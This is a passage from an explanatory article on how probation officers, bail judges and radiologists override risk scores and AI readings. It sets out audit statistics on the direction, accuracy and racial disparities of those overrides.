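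The written reasons officers gave suggest one cause of the upward bias. In the 2020 study, the most common reason for a discretionary override was substance abuse, at 25%, and more than half of the reasons were things the PCRA already measures, such as drug problems or a criminal record. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. The retail planners similarly adjusted for discounts already in the forecast, but here counting a problem twice always raises the risk level. Other reasons, such as electronic location monitoring, had more to do with the officer's workload than with risk.

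### Room to move up or down

As with the lie-detection verdicts, the limits of the scale can make even random overrides lean one way. Suppose a tool rates 900 of 1,000 people as low risk, 80 as medium and 20 as high. Officers override a random tenth of each group, tossing a coin when they could move a person either up or down. They move 90 low-risk and 4 medium-risk people up, and 4 medium-risk and 2 high-risk people down. So 94 of their 100 overrides go up, about the same share as in Ontario.

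A figure like 94% is hard to interpret without knowing the risk levels people started at. In the federal system, the PCRA rated 32% of people as low risk and 8.5% as high. If officers had picked people to override at random, and picked the direction at random for anyone who could move either way, about 62% of overrides would have gone up. The actual share was 99%. At the two middle levels, where officers could move people either way, more than 98% of all overrides and about 96% of the discretionary ones went up. Officers raised 15.5% of the people rated low but lowered only 33 of the roughly 22,000 rated high, or about 0.15%.

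Quebec's adults had more room to move down, since their average score of 20.3 was already in the second-highest level. The LS/CMI's manual lets officers lower a person by only one level but raise them by any number. Frechette and Lussier suggest that this rule may lead officers to think the tool is more likely to underestimate risk than to overestimate it. The limit can't have blocked many downward overrides, though, because it still allowed one-level cuts, and 90% of all overrides moved people by a single level.

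The excess of upward overrides in Quebec came almost entirely from people with low scores. Officers overrode the scores of 12.6% of adults who scored 10 or less, nearly always upwards, but 2.3% of those who scored higher. These rates imply that about 350 of the 650 overrides involved low scorers, and that the remaining 300 or so were split roughly evenly between upward and downward. Officers made upward overrides for 54% of the low scorers who had been convicted of a violent or sexual offence and whom they saw as intimidating or controlling.

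In Georgia, by contrast, officers lowered people's risk levels more often than they raised them, even at the middle of the three levels, where they could do either. They moved 943 people down from that level and 570 up. The sample contains only people near a cut-off, so everyone at the middle level was close to either the level below or the level above. If more of them were close to the level below, that could explain part of the difference.

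### Accuracy before and after

Most of these studies measure accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means the levels rank people perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Frechette and Lussier use a scale on which 0.56 is low, 0.64 moderate and 0.71 high.

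In Ontario, the adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. The federal study calculated the AUC for overridden people only, using arrests within two years:

| Type of override | Original level | Adjusted level |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Policy, sex offence | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Most of the overall loss came from the sex-offence policy. When nearly everyone in a group is at the same level, nearly every comparison is a tie and the AUC must be close to 0.5. Officers' own choices also made the ranking worse, but by much less.

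Other research mostly agrees. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight tools and found that the AUC among overridden people fell from 0.674 to 0.593. *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (Schmidt, Killen and colleagues, 2024) found that prediction fell to chance among overridden young people, though there were only about 136 of them. Parent and colleagues found no gain in accuracy. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) found that the original levels predicted better in Ohio, but Cohen and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy also fell in Guay and Parent's study, where most overrides lowered the risk level, so downward overrides can hurt prediction too.

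The AUC measures how well the levels rank people, which is a matter of skill. It can't detect a lean. If officers could raise everyone by one level, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. To find the excess shift, an auditor has to ask whether the people who moved up reoffended at the rate typical of their old level or of their new one. The 2016 federal study makes this comparison, using arrests within 12 months:

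| Original level | Arrested: stayed / moved to high | Arrested for violence: stayed / moved to high | Monthly contacts: stayed / moved to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% / 4.2% | 0.6% / 0.6% | 1.1 / 3.1 |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% / 10.8% | 2.2% / 2.7% | 1.7 / 3.3 |
| Moderate | 21.0% / 21.0% | 5.3% / 5.3% | 2.5 / 3.7 |
| High | 32.0% / – | 8.7% / – | 3.3 / – |

People whom officers moved to a higher risk level were arrested about as often as people who started at the same level and stayed there. The warranted shift was therefore close to zero, and almost all of the net shift (about +9% of everyone assessed) was excess.

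Frechette and Lussier warn against this kind of inference. If an officer correctly spots a dangerous person and closer supervision prevents a crime, the low arrest rate will make a good override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues (2020) reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate among overridden people is 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted risk levels. But both figures come from the same people and the same arrests, so they would be equal whatever effect supervision had.

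The table makes it much more likely that the original scores were about right. If the officers had been right, people moved to the high level would have had a true risk of about 32%, and supervision would have had to lower it to the rate for their original score (4%, 11% or 21%). Yet people who originally scored high received about as many contacts, and 32% of them were still arrested.

There is some evidence from Georgia that supervision helps. People whom officers had moved up were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested within three years, while moving people down made no detectable difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that the stricter supervision worked. They argue that officers chose people with more violent records, which should have raised the arrest rate. But the people moved up were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes, which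 could have lowered it. The analysis adjusts for recorded differences like these, but not for what only the officer knew. Even if the whole effect is real, it is far too small to explain the gap between 4% and 32% in the federal figures.

### Rare but severe harm

Officers may raise someone's level because they fear a terrible crime, even if it is unlikely. Many federal officers thought the system should "err on the side of caution" with people convicted of sex offences. Like the planners, they were arguing that one kind of error does more harm than the other, but with much more at stake. A count of all arrests can't test this argument, because it gives a petty theft the same weight as a rape.

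Arrests for violence are a fairer test, and they don't show that officers could pick out the dangerous people. Of the 1,272 people officers moved from low to high, 0.6% were arrested for violence within a year, the same rate as among those who stayed low. The only visible difference was among people rated low/moderate. It amounts to about six extra arrests among 1,157 people and could easily be chance. Cohen and colleagues also describe a 2016 Canadian study of 388 young people in which overrides, all upwards, made the tool worse at predicting violent and sexual reoffending as well as other crimes.

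These tests are inconclusive, because officers might have recognised a few very dangerous people without it showing in the figures. The 0.6% is only about eight people, the federal definition of violence combines assault with homicide, and one year is a short time to observe a rare crime.

Still, fear of severe harm can explain only some of the overrides. In the 2020 federal study, officers cited a history or risk of violence for 12% of discretionary overrides and a history of sex offending for 10%, so at most about a fifth mentioned either. The explanation fits Quebec better, where officers concentrated their overrides on low scorers convicted of violent or sexual offences. Frechette and Lussier describe this partly as "dread", a tendency to give too much weight to frightening but rare events. They also think officers may use overrides to manage risk rather than predict it. An officer can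 accept that a person is unlikely to reoffend and still want to see them every week because a new offence could cause severe harm.

Reoffending statistics can't refute that reasoning, since it depends on how bad a crime would be and not on how likely it is. But closer supervision takes up officers' time, and McCafferty cites research suggesting that young people whose risk is overestimated can become more criminal than they would have been if supervised at the correct level. The reasoning also doesn't fit the federal policy, under which officers were supposed to use an override when the PCRA score misstated a person's risk of reoffending. An officer who agreed with the score but feared a grave crime therefore had to record that fear as a disagreement about probability, unless the person belonged to one of the four policy groups.

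## Bail judges who depart from release recommendations

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release them on a promise to return to court (release on recognizance), attach conditions such as regular check-ins, require them to pay a sum of money first, or keep them in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score and a recommendation. Most of the tools that produce these use older statistical methods rather than machine learning, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges.

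Bail decisions are harder to audit than probation scores or sales forecasts. A person in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime on the street, so nobody finds out whether the judge needed to detain them.

### Rates and counts in one city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as prior convictions, pending charges and age at first arrest. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrests and release for everyone else, in most cases with check-ins by phone or in person.

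The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation, and details that the tool leaves out, such as whether the person is homeless. Judges generally make up their minds from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes.

| | Detained | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 2,721 | 3,142 (lenient overrides) | 5,863 |
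| Tool recommends release | 3,784 (harsh overrides) | 28,208 | 31,992 |
| Total | 6,505 | 31,350 | 37,855 |

Judges' overrides produced a net shift towards detention of 1.7% of all cases, although their override rates alone make them look lenient. They overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and only 12% of the recommendations to release, but the tool recommended release in 84.5% of cases. Per 100 cases, judges therefore overrode 10.0 recommendations to release and 8.3 recommendations to detain.

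If the judges had overridden release and detention recommendations at the same rate, about 85% of their overrides would have been in the harsh direction, because the tool recommended release far more often. The actual share was 55%. The judges were therefore more willing to override a detention recommendation than a release recommendation, but they still sent slightly more people to jail than the tool recommended.

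Even this near balance depends on how the study treats money bail. Angelova and colleagues classify each case by what happened to the defendant, so someone who paid bail counts as released and someone who couldn't pay counts as detained. The tool never recommends money bail, but judges set it for 82% of the people in the "lenient override" group, and some of those judges may have expected the amount to keep the person in jail. Judges also set it for 32% of the 28,208 people whose release counts as following the tool.

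That second group is about 9,000 people whom the judge treated more harshly than the tool recommended. They bring the total number of harsh overrides to about 12,800, or 40% of all release recommendations. The lenient count might rise too, since some people with a detention recommendation may have stayed in jail only because they couldn't pay bail, but it can't exceed 5,863, the number of detention recommendations. The overrides therefore leaned clearly towards harshness when measured by what the judges ordered.

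Angelova and colleagues follow earlier research in treating bail as a yes/no decision, in which a low amount means release and a high amount means detention. They support this choice with evidence that money bail doesn't change how people behave once they are out. Their classification works well for measuring accuracy, but it hides much of the direction of judges' overrides.

A pretrial services officer reviewed the tool's output before the judge did and could recommend an override in the report, with a supervisor's approval. Officers did this in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. Among people the tool recommended releasing, the study's figures imply that judges detained roughly 40% of those an officer wanted held and about 9% of the rest. But officers had recommended only 31% of the judges' harsh overrides.

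### Outcomes that nobody can see

The study measures error by pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The misconduct rate was 29% among people whom judges released against the tool's recommendation, compared with 14% among people whom both the tool and the judge favored releasing. These rates give an auditor some evidence about lenient overrides. There are no outcomes for the 3,784 harsh overrides, in which judges detained people whom the tool recommended releasing, so an auditor can't tell which of them would have attended every hearing and avoided arrest.

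The problem of missing outcomes, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the selective label problem, affects judges as well as auditors. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never learns that a jailed defendant would not have committed one.

One simple fix is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia that made this assumption. The assumption is wrong if judges jail people for good reasons that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, because the jailed group is then more dangerous than released people with the same scores.

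Another approach is to assume first that none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have. In the mid-Atlantic study, 98% of the judges did worse than the tool under the first assumption, and none did under the second. An auditor can't conclude anything from that range without further assumptions.

### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

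Angelova and colleagues use the court's schedule to solve the problem. The court runs day and night, and judges rotate through the shifts. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on when the arrest happened, so judges who work the same kind of shift in the same period get similar defendants. The researchers checked that recorded case characteristics were balanced across judges. If one judge releases 95% of defendants and another releases 75%, the stricter judge is jailing people much like some of those the lenient judge releases, and the lenient judge's cases show how such people behave once released.

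The first step is to estimate how many defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Suppose judge A releases 70% of defendants and 10% of those released commit misconduct, while judge B releases 85% and 12% of those released do. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, so about 14 in every 100 defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. Judge B releases 85 of every 100 defendants, and 10.2 of them (12%) commit misconduct. The other 3.8 must be among the 15 whom judge B jails, so about a quarter of those 15 would have committed misconduct if released.

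With all 62 judges, the line reaches 14.7% at full release. The researchers then repeat this for only the defendants whose risk scores fall below a given cut-off. For defendants recommended for release, the estimate is 13.8%, which is the misconduct rate the city would have had if judges had followed every recommendation. Other cut-offs give the tool's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%.

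The last step compares each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive number means the judge's choices made decisions less accurate. Estimates for single judges are noisy, so the researchers correct for chance before calculating the share of judges who did better or worse than the tool.

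Comparing the judge with the tool at the same release rate separates the judge's threshold from the judge's skill. Suppose a judge agrees with the tool about who is riskier than whom but releases 90% of defendants instead of 84.5%. She overrides many detention recommendations, starting with the least risky defendants. Her misconduct rate is the same as the tool's at 90%, so her effect is zero. If another judge also releases 90% but chooses the extra people badly, his misconduct rate is higher than the tool's at 90%, and the difference is due to poor skill alone.

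The formula is therefore designed to exclude direction. Judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to more than 95%, so some judges were far stricter than the tool and others far more lenient, but either kind of judge can score zero.

### How well the judges did

About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. The later journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), reports the same split.

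The working paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing people at random, but this result is much less robust than the comparison with the tool. The estimate falls to 41% without the adjustment for shifts and to 20% if misconduct means only missing court, but rises to 92% with a more flexible line. The share of judges who did worse than the tool stays high, at 76% for missed court dates alone, 89% for new arrests alone and 94% for violent arrests alone.

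The estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if released also allows a rough calculation of the excess shift. The tool recommended detention for 15.5% of defendants, 0.8 points above that estimate. Judges, or the bail they set, kept 17.2% in jail, 2.5 points above it. By this measure, the warranted shift was slightly towards release, but the judges shifted towards detention. The margin of error is about two points in either direction, so the lean towards detention is probably real but its size is uncertain.

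The number of people detained also doesn't have to match the number who would commit misconduct. The judges are instructed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, which doesn't determine how many they should detain.

The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. If 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct when released, the rate among those jailed would have been only about 9%. Given the margin of error, that rate could be as high as 16% or even 20%, but there is no sign that the judges were jailing an especially risky group. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate. The number of incidents would have risen, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

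The judges who were most likely to outperform the tool overrode it about as often as the others, and at similar risk scores. They differed in how they used information that the tool leaves out. The weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct. Among the better judges, the difference was 3 points. Judges who had been police officers were 25 points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

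These results depend on a few assumptions:

- Within a shift and period, chance decides which judge gets which case.
- The line through the judges' results continues to full release. Many judges already release nearly everyone with a low score, so it usually doesn't have to stretch far. When the researchers stopped the line at the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst for everyone else, the share of judges who did worse than the tool was still between 87% and 90%.
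- Judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in that city requires. A judge who jails people as a punishment would look unskilled here. So might a judge who cares mainly about serious crimes, but weighting each offence by its cost to society gave 91%, almost the same result.

The finding may not apply to other tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomized trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment, a score built from nine factors. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time and made about as many errors as judges who didn't see them. An analysis of the same tool found it harsher than judges working alone, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who wouldn't have reoffended. When a tool is harsher than judges in this way, an auditor should hope to find lenient overrides.

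### New York City

When judges in New York City depart from their tool's recommendations, they are mostly harsher than it recommends. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments (first court appearances) from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool scores each person from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to come back to court. It recommended release without conditions for 88% of people and advised against it for 9%. For the other 4% (figures are rounded), it suggested the judge consider all options. The city still uses a version of the tool, now with eight factors, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026).

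Judges released only 63% of people without conditions. Even if the tool had recommended unconditional release for all of them, judges treated at least 25 of every 100 defendants more harshly than it recommended. They were more lenient than the tool recommended with at most about 2 of every 100, because they ignored at most a quarter of the recommendations against unconditional release in any category of charge.

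| Charge | Recommended for release without conditions | Judge was harsher than that | Judge released without conditions despite a recommendation against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 70% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 49% | 11% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 17% | 25% |

For misdemeanors, the rate of lenient overrides is higher than the rate of harsh ones, but harsh overrides outnumber lenient ones, as in the mid-Atlantic city. For violent felonies, harsh overrides have both a much higher rate and a much higher count.

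Some of the contrast between the two cities comes from how the researchers count departures. In New York, supervised release counts as a departure if the tool recommended release without conditions. In the mid-Atlantic city, release counts as release even when the person had to pay bail. Counting only bail and detention as harsh lowers the New York figure for violent felonies from 70% to 41%. Counting every case where a judge set money bail against a release recommendation as harsh raises the mid-Atlantic figure from 12% to 40%. Judges in the two cities may be more alike than the published override rates suggest.

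Goh and colleagues also warn that a departure may not be an override. Judges receive the recommendation, but nobody records whether they read it. Some may decide every case without using it and agree with it only by coincidence.

Under New York law, bail is for making sure people return to court, and judges may not detain someone because they seem dangerous, so the harsh departures look hard to defend. Among people recommended for unconditional release who were free before trial, 90% came to every court date, as did 92% of those charged with violent felonies. The tool is already stricter with violent felonies than its own predictions justify. It requires a higher score before recommending release, even though people facing these charges are more likely than others to return.

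However, these attendance figures cover only people who were released, so New York, like everywhere else, has no outcomes for people who were detained. Goh and colleagues conclude that judges "overrated" criminal history and unstable housing, which the tool already counts. That is plausible, and the mid-Atlantic judges seem to have done the same. They were 13 to 15 points less likely to release people on probation or parole, which the score already counts, than others with the same risk score. But Goh and colleagues didn't use the random assignment of judges, or any other method, to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released. They can show that judges gave these factors extra weight, but not how much of it was wrong.

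The pattern of charges suggests that many judges consider public safety, regardless of the law. In violent felony cases, they followed 48% of recommendations for unconditional release when the charge was assault but only 11% when it involved a firearm, even though people facing felony weapons charges are more likely than others to return to court. The confusion comes partly from the law, under which judges are also supposed to consider a history of using or possessing guns and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. If only return to court matters, nearly all of the shift in gun cases is probably excess. If danger matters too, a tool that predicts only attendance can't show how much of the shift is warranted.

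### Blame

Judges have a selfish reason to lean towards detention, because a mistaken release can become public, but nobody can prove a detention was mistaken without seeing what the defendant would have done if released. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation can change how judges weigh these two mistakes even if it contains no new information.

Kentucky judges already had access to a risk score that sorted cases into low, moderate and high risk. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for people at low or moderate risk, without changing how the score was calculated. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared these cases with high-risk ones, which got no such recommendation, before and after the change. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 50%, which suggests that judges weren't using the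 tool only to learn about risk.

Part of that increase occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk score, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the rest leaves an increase of 30% to 40% for marginal cases, those just below the cut-off for high risk. She also checked people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Their low risk was obvious without a score, yet lenient decisions became about 15 percentage points more common for them too.

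Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges because whoever designed it takes some of the blame if a released person commits a crime. Her results fit this explanation well, but they don't measure blame. A recommendation also shows judges what the court system expects of them and gives them an easy default when they are busy. Either could have made Kentucky's judges more lenient even if they didn't fear blame. The experiment does rule out the explanation that judges were simply learning more about risk.

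Elections come closer to a direct test, because they change how closely the public watches judges but not who the defendants are. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges up for re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The extra caution barely changed misconduct rates.

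Judges also become stricter after a frightening case. In the mid-Atlantic study, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the four shifts after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. The drop was concentrated among people whom the tool recommended releasing, so it came mostly from harsh overrides. It had disappeared by the fourth shift. Judges could have feared making the same mistake, or the case could just have been vivid in their memory. They weren't reacting to being blamed, because the judge hearing the case usually wasn't the one who had released that person.

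A recommendation gives judges only limited protection from blame. New York's judges also have one to point to, yet they still depart from it in 70% of violent felony cases. Perhaps a score for court attendance is a poor defense when the press reports a shooting by someone the judge released.

### Race

In New York, the tool recommended unconditional release for nearly the same share of Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies (78%, 78% and 77%). Judges followed that recommendation for 26% of Black people, 32% of Hispanic people and 43% of white people. They set bail or ordered detention for 44%, 39% and 29%, respectively.

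After Goh and colleagues adjusted for charges, criminal history, housing and other recorded differences, the gap between Black and white people in how often judges followed the recommendation fell from 17 percentage points to 9. They attribute much of the original gap to the extra weight judges put on criminal history and housing. Double-counting these factors can therefore widen a racial gap even if the judge never considers race. The remaining 9 points could reflect discrimination or differences the data don't record. The researchers had only broad categories of charge, one of which combined robbery with homicide.

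The mid-Atlantic figures show a smaller gap in the same direction. They imply that judges overrode about 13% of release recommendations for non-white defendants and 10% for white defendants. The rates for lenient overrides were almost identical, at 53% and 54%, so an audit of those alone would have missed the racial difference. The reaction to frightening cases differed much more by race, with release rates falling by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

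Angelova and colleagues also compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About two thirds of the judges had a larger racial gap in release rates than the tool would have produced, and one third had a smaller one. Judges with smaller gaps tended to be more accurate, so the less accurate judges weren't sacrificing accuracy for fairness.

Getting judges to follow recommendations more often won't necessarily close these gaps. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2023) found that the new recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others did. Even if each judge had applied the recommendations equally to everyone, the gap would still have grown if the judges who followed them most had more white defendants.

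## Radiologists who disagree with AI readings of scans

Radiologists often work with AI systems that read the same scans. These systems are neural networks trained on thousands of images, unlike the simple scores that judges and probation officers use. It is easier to find out whether a reading was correct than whether a bail decision was, because a missed disease often comes to light later, although that can take years.

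### Blood clots in the lungs

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs and kills more than 30% of untreated patients. The data cover 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists at a large academic health system. Eight sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. Both an AI output and a radiologist's diagnosis are available for 53,880 scans.

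When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Other scans keep their place in the queue and get a grey marker. A radiologist reads every scan and signs the report. The published percentages give these approximate counts:

| | Radiologist: clot | Radiologist: no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
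| AI: clot | 4,806 | 938 | 5,744 |
| AI: no clot | 846 | 47,290 | 48,136 |
| Total | 5,652 | 48,228 | 53,880 |

Radiologists rejected 16.3% of the AI's flags and 1.8% of its clearances. But the AI cleared far more scans than it flagged, so the two kinds of override were almost equal in number, at 1.7% and 1.6% of all scans. The net shift was only about −0.2%.

The study also averages the rates across radiologists, which gives slightly different figures of 15.9% for flags and 2.8% for clearances. In these averages, a radiologist who read seven scans counts as much as one who read a thousand. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, and on average they found a clot in 5.3% of the scans that the AI had cleared. The 42 busiest read about three quarters of all scans, and their average was 1.8%.

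The average over radiologists describes a typical radiologist, but an auditor who wants the net shift needs the count of scans, which describes what happens to a typical patient. Multiplying the 48,136 clearances by the radiologists' average of 2.8% gives about 1,350 upward overrides instead of the actual 846, which makes the net shift appear to be +0.8% when it is negative.

Some of these disagreements may not be overrides, because a radiologist, like New York's judges, can disagree with an output without having considered it. The radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, and the typical radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's image for only about a third of alerts.

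### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags over time

Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of flags in the first year and 12% to 13% by the second, and the rate roughly levelled off after that. They overturned 2% to 3% of clearances throughout. These yearly rates are simple averages across sites, so they give only rough counts. If the AI flagged the same share of scans every year and upward overrides stayed at 1.6% of scans, the net shift went from about −1.6% in the first year to +0.2% in the second. Overrides were therefore nearly balanced over the whole period but leaned towards clearing scans early on.

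Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. An invented example shows why an override log can't distinguish the two. Suppose that 85 of every 100 flags are correct and 15 are wrong:

| | Correct flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | All flags rejected | Clots missed | False diagnoses |
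|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 17 | 13 | 30 | 17 | 2 |
| Second year, after learning | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Second year, after growing deference | 7 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 9 |

Rejections fall from 30 to 13 in both cases. Learning removes the mistaken rejections and keeps the correct ones, while deference removes some of each. Even deference reduces total errors here, from 19 to 16, because most flags are correct. But it replaces missed clots with false diagnoses, which lead to patients receiving blood thinners they don't need.

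To tell the explanations apart, an auditor needs to know which flags were correct. Experts could re-read a sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the AI's output or the original report. If radiologists were learning, they would reject fewer correct flags over time but still reject most of the wrong ones. If they were deferring more, their rejection rate for wrong flags would fall too.

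Radiologists who were becoming more deferential should also have overturned fewer of the AI's clearances. The average rate at which they did so hardly changed, which is weak evidence for learning over deference, but the median radiologist's rate fell sharply.

Staff turnover could also explain part of the drop. The average radiologist read these scans in only about 20 months, so the radiologists in the second year were not all the same people as in the first. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), a feasibility study, describes a way to allow for this. The method orders each radiologist's cases by time, then estimates how the chance of agreeing with the AI changes from one session to the next, with a separate starting level for each radiologist.

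Radiologists' own accounts support both explanations. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one radiologist described learning where the AI tends to be wrong and rechecking those findings, while another described becoming "more accepting" with use. At a department that had adopted a clot detector, the share of radiologists who felt more secure in their reports because of it rose from 46% to 78% between two surveys six months apart, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*. Either learning or deference could explain that rise.

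### How much individual radiologists differ

Some radiologists at the eight sites seem to have rejected flags far more often than others. In the first year, the 95th percentile of radiologists' rejection rates was about 65%, meaning that one radiologist in twenty rejected at least that share of flags. It fell to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The median rejection rate fell from around 20% to zero over the same five years.

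Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists still differ widely after years of using the AI. Some of this variation must be chance, since many of them saw very few flags. A radiologist who rejects 13% of flags in the long run but sees only five in a year has about an even chance of rejecting none that year. One who sees two flags and rejects one has a rate of 50%. Angelova and colleagues corrected for this noise when they compared bail judges, but these percentiles are uncorrected, so the real differences are probably smaller.

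Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of the AI's flags, and male radiologists rejected 18.0%. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the study also tested several other characteristics. Years of experience made no clear difference.

Radiologists who looked at the AI's image for about a quarter of alerts rejected 9% of flags, the lowest rate. Those who looked least often and those who looked most often both rejected 19%, perhaps because the former were ignoring the alerts and the latter were checking them carefully. If so, two radiologists with the same override rate could need opposite advice.

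### Whether the radiologists were right

Only 1,375 of 35,896 patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot when the AI found none, 54% had a second scan on which neither the AI nor the radiologist found one. This is weak evidence that the radiologists were usually wrong, because the published percentages imply that this group contained only 48 people. Treatment may also have dissolved some clots before the second scan. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second only 36% of the time.

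Radiologists had rejected the AI's flags for an even smaller group of about 26 people. In eight of them, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot on the second scan. The first radiologist may have missed those clots, or the clots may have formed after the first scan.

Expert review gives better evidence. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) covers 32,501 scans at Northwell Health. Thoracic radiologists reviewed every case in which the AI and the original radiologist disagreed. They sided with the original radiologist in 85.6% of the cases where only the AI had reported a clot and 89.8% of those where only the radiologist had.

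The figures imply that the original radiologists reported about 540 clots that the AI had not flagged and rejected about 175 of its flags, so three quarters of their overrides changed a negative reading to a positive one. About 55 of the added clots and 25 of the rejections were mistakes. If the AI and the radiologist were right whenever they agreed, the radiologists' net shift was about +1.1% of scans and their excess shift only +0.1%. Almost all of the net shift was warranted because this AI missed about 15% of confirmed clots.

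When readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) in Singapore disagreed with an AI, they were wrong much more often if only the AI suspected cancer than if only they did. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI was right in two thirds of the 236 readings in which it suspected cancer and a consultant did not, and in 73% of the 683 such readings by junior residents. When only the consultant suspected cancer, the consultant was right 80% of the time. Whichever of the two suspected cancer was usually right, but far more of the flags would be false in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

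### Breast screening in Stockholm

Many European screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, an AI made by the company Lunit read them too. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Radiology*, report the results for 54,991 women:

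| Flagged by | Women | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panels overturned about 76% of the AI's flags, while radiologists and panels together overturned 1.2% of its clearances. The net shift was about −3% of all women. A lean in that direction is expected, because a panel's job is to weed out false alarms. But panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI, even though, among the women they recalled, cancer was over six times as common in those flagged only by the AI.

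### The outcome test

Economists use this kind of comparison, called the outcome test, to look for discrimination. Gary Becker proposed it in 1957, and *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular methods in the field. To test a bank, for example, researchers compare how often borrowers from two groups repay their loans, rather than how often the bank approves their applications. If the bank holds one group to a higher standard, borrowers from that group should repay more often.

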